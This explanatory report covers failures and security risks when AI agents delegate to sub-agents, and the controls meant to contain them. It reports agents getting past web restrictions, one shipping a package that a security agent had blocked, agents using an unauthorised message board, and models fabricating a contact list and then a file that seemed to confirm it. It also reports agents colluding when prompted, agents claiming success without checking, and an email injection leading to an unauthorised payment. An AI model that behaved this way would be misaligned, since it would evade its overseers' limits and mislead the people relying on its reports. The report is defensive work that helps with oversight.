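A lost constraint does less harm if the agent lacks the permissions it would need to break it. With a read-only database login, the clean-up worker would have got an error instead of deleting the addresses. It could delete them because it ran under the orchestrator's account, which had permission to change the whole database.

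*DelegateGuard* (2026) points out that delegation transfers authority as well as work. The transfer of authority is less visible. A person who reads the handover to the clean-up worker sees the task but not the worker's permissions. effGen's sub-agents inherit everything by default, which is convenient because an orchestrator can't always predict which permissions a job will require, and a sub-agent with too few gets stuck.

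*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists an attacker gaining control of a sub-agent as a separate threat. The damage depends on what the sub-agent is permitted to do, which may be far more than its task needs.

Permissions can also widen as a task passes from one agent to the next. Li and colleagues describe a delegated task that begins as read-only inspection and ends with an agent editing the live system's settings. This can happen when the handover describes the goal but not the limits, and the next agent assumes it may use any tool it has.

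### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a single-agent example. An employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, so it runs the query and returns the answer.

To define this formally, let R be the set of permitted pairs of actor and resource. The agent is a confused deputy when it opens a resource for the user although

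(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

The system checks the agent's permission when it should check the user's. The access control still works as designed, because the agent does have permission.

With sub-agents, the request may come from another agent instead of a person. In the payment example, suppose a research sub-agent can only read the web, while the page optimiser can edit the shop's code. If the researcher recommends adding code to the payment page and the optimiser adds it, the researcher has in effect edited the page. If the recommendation came from a web page, whoever wrote that web page has in effect edited the payment page too.

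*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how text in an email can lead to a payment order that the user never authorised. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The payment service accepts the order because the sub-agent has a valid credential. The service can confirm which agent is calling, but it cannot detect that the request originated in an email.

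The same paper lists three differences from the traditional problem in operating systems. An agent's decisions depend on its prompt and vary from run to run. Authority is spread across people, companies, sub-agents and services. The harmful request arrives as ordinary text in a document or tool result, rather than as an explicit command that a program could check.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a variant that needs no existing deputy, in which an agent that isn't permitted to do something creates a sub-agent that is and delegates the action to it. This is possible only in systems that let an agent give a sub-agent permissions that the agent itself lacks. An on-demand orchestrator that assigns tools it can't use directly, as in AOrchestra, does this by design, so something other than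 the orchestrator's own permissions has to limit what its sub-agents can do.

### Untrusted text that returns as a trusted report

When an agent opens a web page itself, the text enters its context as the result of a web request, so the agent has some sign that a stranger wrote it. If a sub-agent reads the page instead, the orchestrator receives a report from an agent it created. The report may mix the sub-agent's own conclusions with claims or instructions from the page without showing which is which.

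Even a page that isn't malicious might recommend a setting that was right for an older version of the payment software. If a summary passed up to the orchestrator leaves out that the advice came from one undated page, the advice looks like the result of an investigation.

An orchestrator could open a sub-agent's source to check a claim, but Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim this way. Agents did sometimes repeat a calculation. In one run, a coordinator accepted quotations from other agents and noted that four separate outlets agreed, without opening any of their pages. The quotations were genuine, but the coordinator would probably have accepted invented ones too.

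Unchecked reports can also make a team give up too early. In another test, only one agent had web access. Its built-in browsing tool didn't work, so it told the others it had no access, although an ordinary command would have reached the web. The team failed the task. In the same situation, an agent running on a different model found the command and got the right answer.

Shared files can make a false claim more convincing. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked for the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. These agents were peers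 running on models that are now old, but an orchestrator and its sub-agents often share files in the same way.

### Uncontrolled spawning

If every agent creates b sub-agents, down to depth d, the number of sub-agents is

b + b² + … + b^d = b(b^d − 1)/(b − 1), for b > 1.

If each agent creates three sub-agents, down to a depth of three levels, the total is 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 sub-agents. With five sub-agents each and five levels, the total is 3,905. If each sub-agent uses 100,000 tokens, the smaller tree uses 3.9 million tokens and the larger one about 390 million. Each agent in the larger tree might judge it reasonable to create five sub-agents, because it sees only its own part of the work.

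Retries multiply in the same way. Suppose the agents at each of three levels try a failing subtask three times before reporting failure. The lowest-level subtask then runs up to 27 times, even if it can't succeed because, for example, the database is offline.

A larger tree also makes the other failures more likely. If the rule about customer data has a 95% chance of surviving each handover, an average of about four of the 27 agents at the bottom of the smaller tree would not receive it. If all 39 sub-agents can write to the database and each has a 1% chance of making a harmful change, the chance of at least one such change is 32%.

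Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running without supervision after the agent that created them has ended. If the shop's owner noticed the problem and cancelled the task, the orchestrator might stop while the clean-up worker went on deleting addresses.

Public evidence about runaway agents rarely separates the effect of spawning sub-agents from other causes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents in deployed systems, including endless loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets. A single agent can cause all of these, so the catalogue doesn't show how much sub-agents add to the problem.

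### Who is responsible for the harm

After the deletion, the owner will want to know which agent caused it and who authorised it. Reid and colleagues treat these as separate problems and give three reasons why the cause can be hard to find:

- The records may be incomplete or spread across the contexts of several agents.
- The records may be complete, but the decisive step is hard to identify.
- There may be no decisive step, because the harm resulted from many actions that were each reasonable.

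The payment example is close to the third case. The orchestrator narrowed a rule, and the page optimiser then weakened it. The database specialist received only a warning and wrote the handover, which the worker followed exactly. Better records would show all this, but they wouldn't settle how to share the blame.

Simpler problems can also hide who authorised the action. If every agent used the same database account, the database's log shows one name for all of them. If an agent works for several people, the log may not show whose task it was doing. Reid and colleagues think existing identity systems can solve both problems when one organisation runs all the agents.

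Responsibility has to rest with a person or an organisation, since an agent can't compensate the customers. Those who might be responsible here include the owner who wrote an ambiguous instruction, the developer who let sub-agents inherit a powerful account, and the company that supplied the model. A chain of agents doesn't rule any of them out, but each can point to a later step that should have prevented the harm.

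### The taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues

The best-known attempt to classify such failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They collected traces, the full records of agents' messages and actions, from seven multi-agent systems working on more than 200 tasks. Six experts labelled the traces using grounded theory, in which researchers start without fixed categories, name the problems they see and refine the names as they read more.

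To test whether the labels were clear, the researchers had different annotators label the same traces. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, a measure of agreement that corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.88 means the annotators agreed 94% of the time. The researchers then built a language-model judge to label more traces, and the collection has since grown to over 1,600.

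The result is 14 failure modes in three groups. The shares are those given in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*.

| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.9% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
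| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

These are shares of the failures that the researchers labelled, so they don't show how often a system fails. The group names can also mislead. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) prints a later set of figures, in which inter-agent misalignment makes up 32.3% of failures. Withholding information accounts for only 0.8 points of this and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9. The largest part, 13.2 points, must be acting against one's own reasoning, which doesn't require a second agent. (That paper presents the overall figures as rates in its own runs, but they repeat the ones Cemri and colleagues had published, so they aren't independent confirmation.)

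Many of the other modes, such as repeating steps or stopping too early, also occur in single agents. So although MAST is a useful checklist for reading traces, it can't show how many failures delegation causes. Measuring that would require labelling a single agent's failures on the same tasks.

### Tests on newer models

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (2026), Sebin, Jha and colleagues, including Cemri, applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that investigates computer outages. Failed runs averaged 2.6 different failure modes with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. The models with fewer failure modes were also better at finding the causes of outages, with average recall of 75.5%, 28.6% and 12.4% respectively.

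The researchers call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, because agents often declared success without checking. But later in the same article, they list it among the problems that agents can recover from. Some failure modes weren't really failures. More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs repeated steps, which makes sense when an agent has to check whether a system is recovering. The traces come from an agent working with tools, not from a chain of delegation, so they test MAST's labels on newer models but not its account of how agents fail together.

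*OrchestraBench* (2026) used prompts to insert five kinds of fault into a chain of dependent calculations, with 30 runs of each kind on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. All three models always recovered from tool errors but never from misleading material in the context or from acting too early. A wrong number from an earlier step is harder to notice than an explicit tool error because it looks like any other number. *OrchestraBench* describes its five faults as MAST modes, although their names don't match MAST's 14, and a chain of calculations is much simpler than real delegated work.

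Shekkizhar and colleagues built a taxonomy of 20 failure modes for agents that represent different parties. It includes failures that happen before any delegation. For example, lead agents often contacted another agent only when the task named documents held by that agent. Otherwise, they might report a document as "not provided" when a single message would have obtained it.

The final scores did not reflect many of these problems. In one negotiation, two agents filed matching $24,000 settlements and passed all ten checks on the result, but one had revealed confidential information about the cause of an outage. Similarly, a designer who looks only at the finished payment page could miss the deleted addresses.

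### Security categories

In December 2025, OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, listed the ten main risks for applications built on agents. The list isn't specifically about sub-agents, but at least six of its categories apply to the payment example. The category descriptions follow summaries in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and in articles from two security vendors, Astrix's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped* and Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026).

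| Category | Meaning | On the payment page |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes what an agent is trying to do | A web page redirects the research sub-agent |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, for example after unsafe delegation | The worker uses its delete command on customers' addresses |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Agents reuse, extend or leak inherited credentials | The worker inherits the orchestrator's database account |
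| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone has compromised a tool, prompt or other component | The optimiser installs a library that an attacker has altered |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Messages between agents lack adequate protection | An outsider changes a handover on its way to a sub-agent |
| Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its intended behaviour | A sub-agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it |

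The categories overlap. The deletion, for example, involves both tool misuse and inherited permissions, and it can happen without an attacker. Astrix emphasises that three of the top four categories concern identities, tools and delegated trust. Astrix has a commercial interest in this point because it sells identity security, but the invoice example supports it, since every credential used there was valid.

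### Risks that arise only between agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to work together, as CooperBench's pairs of programmers did. Conflict arises when agents' goals differ, which can happen even among sub-agents that serve one user, as when the performance optimiser and the security reviewer disagreed about caching. Collusion is cooperation that defeats the purpose of keeping agents separate, for example if a reviewer and an optimiser both skip a check to finish sooner.

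In Shekkizhar and colleagues' simulated markets, some models acting as buyers colluded almost every time a prompt encouraged it, while others consistently refused. None colluded without such a prompt. An orchestrator therefore shouldn't assume that two agents will collude, but it also shouldn't rely on their independence if another agent's text can influence both.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Selection pressure is easy to overlook in a system that keeps its specialists. If an orchestrator reuses the sub-agents that report success most often, it may end up with the ones that check their work least.

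### Agents that exceeded their task in 2026

In Shekkizhar and colleagues' 2026 runs, several agents exceeded their authority. In one simulated software release, the security agent marked a malicious package as blocked but had no power to stop the release, and the release engineer shipped it anyway. In tests that restricted web access, some agents looked for a way around the restriction, and one team with no permitted access reached the web. The companies were simulated, so the runs show what current agents may do under pressure but not what harm they have done to real customers.

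In July 2026, agents in a cyber-security evaluation communicated on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's investigation the following month. OpenAI had assumed the agents were isolated from one another. They were not ordinary sub-agents, but the case shows that starting agents in separate contexts doesn't guarantee that they stay separate.

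## Supervising a chain of delegation

In the payment-page example, the owner's ban on touching customer data was lost in the handovers, and the last worker deleted addresses. A system shouldn't depend on every agent passing on every rule. Even with the ban lost, a database account without permission to delete would have stopped the worker, an approval step would have let the owner decide, and comparing the customer table before and after would have revealed the deletions.

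### Permissions that can only shrink

The most dependable safeguard acts before the run. The program gives each sub-agent only those permissions that its creator has and that its own task needs. If Pᵢ is the set of permissions at level i of the chain, and Nᵢ₊₁ is the set that the next task needs, then

Pᵢ₊₁ = Pᵢ ∩ Nᵢ₊₁.

A sub-agent can't have a permission that the agent above it lacks. If the owner lets the orchestrator edit the page's code and read query timings but not delete customer records, no sub-agent can delete them, whatever its handover contains. The drawback is that if a sub-agent turns out to need another permission, such as permission to add an index, it has to send a request back up the chain and wait.

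*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends this rule and adds that permissions should cover specific operations, such as reading certain rows, instead of a whole database. It also suggests separate permissions for what an agent may grant to others. An orchestrator like AOrchestra's needs these because it hands out tools that it can't use itself. Under the rule alone, its sub-agents would have no tools.

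They suggest enforcing the rule along a chain with credentials based on macaroons, an existing type of access token. The service that owns the data uses a secret key k to sign a token. The signature is s₀ = HMAC(k, token ID), where HMAC is a function that is impractical to reverse. An agent that adds a restriction c₁ calculates s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and passes on c₁ and s₁ but not s₀. The next agent can add another restriction in the same way, but it can't remove c₁ without s₀. The service knows k, so it can recalculate every signature and check every restriction.

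Current products apply the rule only partly. In Claude Code, the built-in sub-agents inherit the main conversation's permission rules, and most have fewer tools. A sub-agent can also work in its own copy of a project. Claude Code then blocks a Bash command if it can't confirm from the command's text that any use of git, the version-control program, stays inside that copy. For PowerShell commands, it checks only the working directory.

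In Codex, a sub-agent inherits its parent's sandbox, the limits on what it can access, unless its role file sets another. But changes the user makes during a session override the role file, according to OpenAI Codex 中文教程, an unofficial Chinese translation of the manual. A reviewer meant to be read-only might therefore gain permission to edit when the user loosens the rules for the main agent. It would then have more permissions than its task needs, though no more than its parent has.

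### Following one token from user to sub-agent

Permissions inside one program don't help an outside service decide whether to trust an agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that many websites use for logins and for sharing data between applications. For the payment page, the process would work like this:

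1. The owner logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed ID token with information about her.
2. She registers the orchestrator with the same provider. An agent-ID token identifies it and can list its capabilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and contains the permitted scope (reading query timings, for instance), an expiry time and an address where services can check whether she has revoked it.
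4. The orchestrator presents the delegation token to the database service, which checks the signatures, the expiry time and the scope before it allows anything.
5. The orchestrator sends the database specialist its task and a description of the limits. The specialist replies with a precise version, such as "read-only access to query timings", which the system logs and either the owner or the orchestrator approves.

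In the earlier invoice example, a token like this would have shown the payment service that the user had authorised only reading. An expiry time also limits the damage if someone steals the token or an agent keeps running after its task is finished.

The last step is weaker than the others because the sub-agent receives a description of the limits instead of a signed restriction like a macaroon's. If the sub-agent then uses its own credentials, the limits work only as long as it follows them. Approval by the orchestrator doesn't help much either if the orchestrator no longer has all of the owner's rules.

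Someone also has to write the scope. South and colleagues suggest that the user describe it in ordinary language, a model translate it into formal rules, and the user check the result. They don't consider ordinary language reliable enough to be the only control. However, a long list of formal rules is hard to check, and they leave measuring the translation's accuracy to future work. Another drawback is that the identity provider can track which services each agent uses.

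### Standards for agent identity

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 extension to the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF) OAuth 2.0 standard, already covers part of a delegation chain. A token can identify both the user and the party acting for them, and record earlier parties in the chain. However, services must ignore the earlier parties when deciding on access, so the record helps with audits but doesn't ensure that permissions narrow with each delegation. South and colleagues propose a delegation token as an addition to these standards.

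Industry has concentrated on payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists protocols from Google, from OpenAI with Stripe, and from Visa for authorising purchases, handling checkout and proving an agent's identity to merchants. It also proposes reserving money before a payment goes through. Suppose two sub-agents share a limit of $800 and each tries to spend $500 at the same time. Each payment is within the limit on its own, so both could pass a simple check. If the first request reserves its $500, the second fails.

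In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues compared four protocols with what they think delegation requires. Later versions of the protocols may have filled some of the gaps they found.

| Protocol | What it provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | A uniform way for models to use tools and data | Partial access to a tool, such as read-only, and rules for long chains |
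| Agent2Agent (A2A) | A way for agents to find each other and report progress | Verification that a task marked as completed really is |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Signed permission to spend up to a limit | A check on the quality of the work before payment |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Standard steps for finding and buying things | Support for tasks that aren't purchases |

### Limits on depth, number, time and money

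Even well-restricted sub-agents can waste money if they multiply. The agent builder from ClickHouse, a database company, allows at most ten listed sub-agents per parent and five levels below the main agent. One run can load up to 50 different sub-agents, but these limits don't necessarily restrict how often each one runs. ClickHouse also silently skips any sub-agent that someone has deleted or that the user can't access. If it skips the security reviewer, the parent could finish without a review, so the program should check that each required report exists.

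*Nested sub-agents and authentication*, a guide to OpenClaw, another agent program, gives defaults of five levels and five active sub-agents per agent. These two limits alone would allow the tree of 3,905 sub-agents calculated earlier, so limits that look modest for each agent can be very loose for the whole run.

Codex's defaults are much tighter. As of April 2026, they allowed six agent threads at once and one level of sub-agents, so a sub-agent could not create its own. These limits matter more now that the user doesn't always decide when to delegate. By September, OpenAI's models could delegate without being asked at the Ultra setting, but still needed a request at the other settings.

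Claude Code can limit the number of turns each sub-agent takes, and an administrator can block delegation by denying access to the tool that starts sub-agents.

A shared token budget limits the total directly. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting that counts tokens across all of Codex's sub-agents and aborts the turn when the budget runs out. Its example allows 100,000 tokens, including cached input. Using the round figures from the start, where the first call takes 10,000 tokens and each later call takes 5,000 more than the one before, a single sub-agent would use up that budget in five calls. A budget this small would stop ordinary work halfway through, so the program should warn the orchestrator early enough for it to save the work done so far.

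### Conditions for delegating

Tomašev and colleagues also consider whether a task should be delegated at all. They recommend doing short, certain and unimportant tasks directly because delegation adds overhead. For other tasks, their most useful criteria are how easily someone can verify the result and whether the action can be undone. An agent can undo drafting an email, for example, but not sending it.

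The main proposed rule is that an agent should delegate a task only if it can verify the outcome. If it can't, it should divide the task further until each part matches an available check, such as a unit test. This works well for speeding up a query but less well for making a payment page more trustworthy, because the smaller parts of a subjective task may be just as hard to verify. Each division also adds handovers.

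A delegator can monitor a task by checking only the outcome or by following the process, which takes more resources but suits long or critical tasks. In a chain where A delegates to B and B to C, A may not be able to observe C. Instead, B checks C's work and signs a report, and A checks whether B is a competent checker. The signature proves who wrote the report and that nobody changed it, but B could still be wrong about C's work.

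Responsibility passes up the chain in the same way. B answers to A for everything C does and can't shift the blame to C. At certain points, called liability firebreaks, an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it in the chain or stop and ask the human to renew its authority. An agent has no money of its own, so in practice a company has to accept the liability.

The paper proposes markets in which agents bid for tasks, build reputations and post deposits that they lose if they fail, but it reports no experiments. Most of these mechanisms also have little relevance to a specialist that an orchestrator creates for ten minutes and then discards, because such an agent has no reputation to protect and may run on the same model as every other candidate. The paper's rules on permissions, verification and reversibility are more useful for these specialists because they don't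 need a market.

### Logs, approval and cancellation

For each action during the run, the log should record which agent took it, which agent created that agent, what the handover was and which permission the action used. The owner could then trace the deletion from the worker back to her original instruction. When one program runs all the agents, it can write this record and keep it where no agent can edit it.

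*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) points out that many commercial models don't expose their reasoning, so investigators have to work from the visible record. Even a complete log of actions may show that the page optimiser weakened a rule but not why.

Some actions should wait for a person's approval, but frequent requests make people approve without reading, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue. If the 39 sub-agents in the smaller tree from the previous section each ask for approval ten times, and each request takes 30 seconds, the owner needs more than three hours to answer them all. If only six irreversible actions need approval, it takes her three minutes, and she can read each request properly. The request should also show her original instruction next to the proposed action, since "delete unused addresses" looks harmless without it.

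When no person is available to approve an action, the safe default is to refuse it. According to the Chinese translation of Codex's manual, an action that needs new approval fails if Codex can't ask for it, and the error goes back to the parent agent.

Cancellation has to reach every descendant, including those whose parent has already finished. The program should first block new sub-agents, then revoke the credentials of all existing ones, and then stop their processes. If it stopped processes first, a surviving agent could create replacements. Short-lived credentials are a useful fallback in case an agent misses the cancellation. If they expire after 15 minutes, the agent loses access within that time, provided that nothing renews them. None of this restores addresses that the worker has already deleted, so the system also needs a backup of the data.

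### Acceptance tests

After the run, the orchestrator needs a way to decide whether to accept the work. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani (2026), a developer at Google, recommends automatic checks that run whenever an agent marks a task finished. If a test fails, the agent has to keep working on it. In his demonstration, a check caught a debugging line that an agent had forgotten to remove. He also recommends having the lead agent approve plans before coding starts. In the same demonstration, the lead rejected a plan that left out a necessary database change.

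Acceptance tests must check what should stay the same as well as what should improve. For the payment page, the test should compare the customer records with a copy made before the run. The person or program that writes the test should work from the owner's original instruction, not from a handover.

### Finding which agent caused a failure

When a test fails, someone has to find out where the chain went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset to measure how well models can do this. The dataset contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure.

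They looked for the decisive error, defined as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If τ is the failed run and τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected, that action is a decisive error when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0,

where Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success. If there are several such errors, the earliest counts as the cause. On the payment page, a correct handover from the orchestrator, the page optimiser or the database specialist would each have prevented the deletion. This definition blames the orchestrator because it came first, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't settle who was most at fault.

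The study tested three ways for a model to find a mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it finds the mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half contains the mistake. With GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once was best at finding the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step was best at finding the exact step, at 14.2%.

The table compares some of these results with newer ones from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The judging model was not given the correct answer to the original task. Some logs came from multi-agent systems generated by an algorithm and had at most ten steps. The rest came from one hand-built system and had up to 130.

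| Method | Generated: agent | Generated: step | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log, GPT-4o | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Step by step, Claude Opus 5 | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Influence graphs, Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Most of the improvement in finding the exact step came with the newer model, since the step-by-step method improved a lot without the graphs. Another recent method, CHIEF, identified the right agent in 72.4% of the hand-built system's failures. But the best result for finding the exact step in those failures was 29.3%, which is too low for an orchestrator to repair a chain automatically without checking the diagnosis.

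Naming the right agent can also be of limited use if the model picks the wrong step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built system's failures but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. An answer that is a few steps off can still save time, because a person can read the surrounding steps. *DeFA* (2026) reports that step-by-step judges came within three steps of the labelled error in about 60% of all Who&When cases. That figure somewhat overstates their accuracy, because a range of three steps either way can cover most of a ten-step log.

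The labels are another weakness. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can score well by exploiting where the labelled step usually appears, and reports that some researchers consider it ill-posed to label a single step as the cause. The cause is known in Who&When Pro, a newer dataset of 12,326 failed runs, because its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

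*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because existing methods already trace almost all the failures in those runs correctly. If the same is true of natural errors, a multi-agent system is both harder to repair and more expensive to run than a single agent.

Models are better at finding patterns across many failures than at diagnosing individual ones. Zhang and colleagues found that all three methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system caused the most failures, though they often made mistakes in individual cases. A developer could use such counts to decide which role file to improve first, but they are weak evidence about which agent caused a particular deletion.

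### Human attention as a limit

Osmani argues that the bottleneck in software has moved from producing code to verifying it. He also applies Amdahl's law to the person supervising the agents. Agents can work in parallel, but one person has to judge and merge their results one at a time, so extra agents only lengthen the queue of results awaiting review.

Suppose an agent needs 60 minutes for each change, and a person needs 15 minutes to review and merge it. Four agents would keep the person fully occupied. Eight agents would produce 64 changes in an eight-hour day, of which the person could review 32. The other 32 would either go unused or be released unread. If better reports cut the review time to ten minutes, the same person could supervise six agents.

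Osmani recommends teams of three to five agents, which fits this arithmetic, but he gives no measurements to support it. He also claims that three focused agents consistently beat one generalist working three times as long. The comparisons at equal cost in the previous sections don't support such a general claim.

Careful checking can be slow. In Zhang and colleagues' work, three experts spent 84.3 hours diagnosing 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were still unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Reviewing a normal code change may be much quicker than this kind of diagnosis by researchers.

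In Cursor's SQLite experiment, a large test suite checked the finished engines, which is evidence that review doesn't always have to be serial. For work that tests can't check, Tomašev and colleagues treat the number of agents one expert can reliably oversee as an open question, and they expect it to vary with the task.

### What an orchestrator can supervise

An orchestrator can do much of the routine supervision. It can check that every expected report has arrived and that no two contradict each other. It can also follow up on files that no sub-agent opened, send doubtful claims to a verifier and replace a sub-agent that is stuck. Osmani suggests replacing an agent with a fresh one after it fails three times on the same error.

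The orchestrator can't be the only check on the work, because it may have caused the problem. In the payment page example, it changed the owner's "do not touch" to "don't change". If it had then reviewed the work against its own wording, it would not have objected to a sub-agent copying the customer data to another server, because copying data doesn't change it. A verifier that gets its instructions from the orchestrator has the same weakness, so the program should give the verifier the owner's exact words.

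The orchestrator also has too little information about its sub-agents' work. In ClickHouse's system, for example, the parent agent receives only a sub-agent's final answer, and malicious text in that answer can influence how the parent evaluates it.

The program that runs the agents should therefore enforce permissions, budgets and cancellation, and write the log, without relying on any model's judgement. The orchestrator can request more access or money, but something outside the chain has to grant it. A fixed rule can approve routine requests, but the owner should approve any request to delete customer data.
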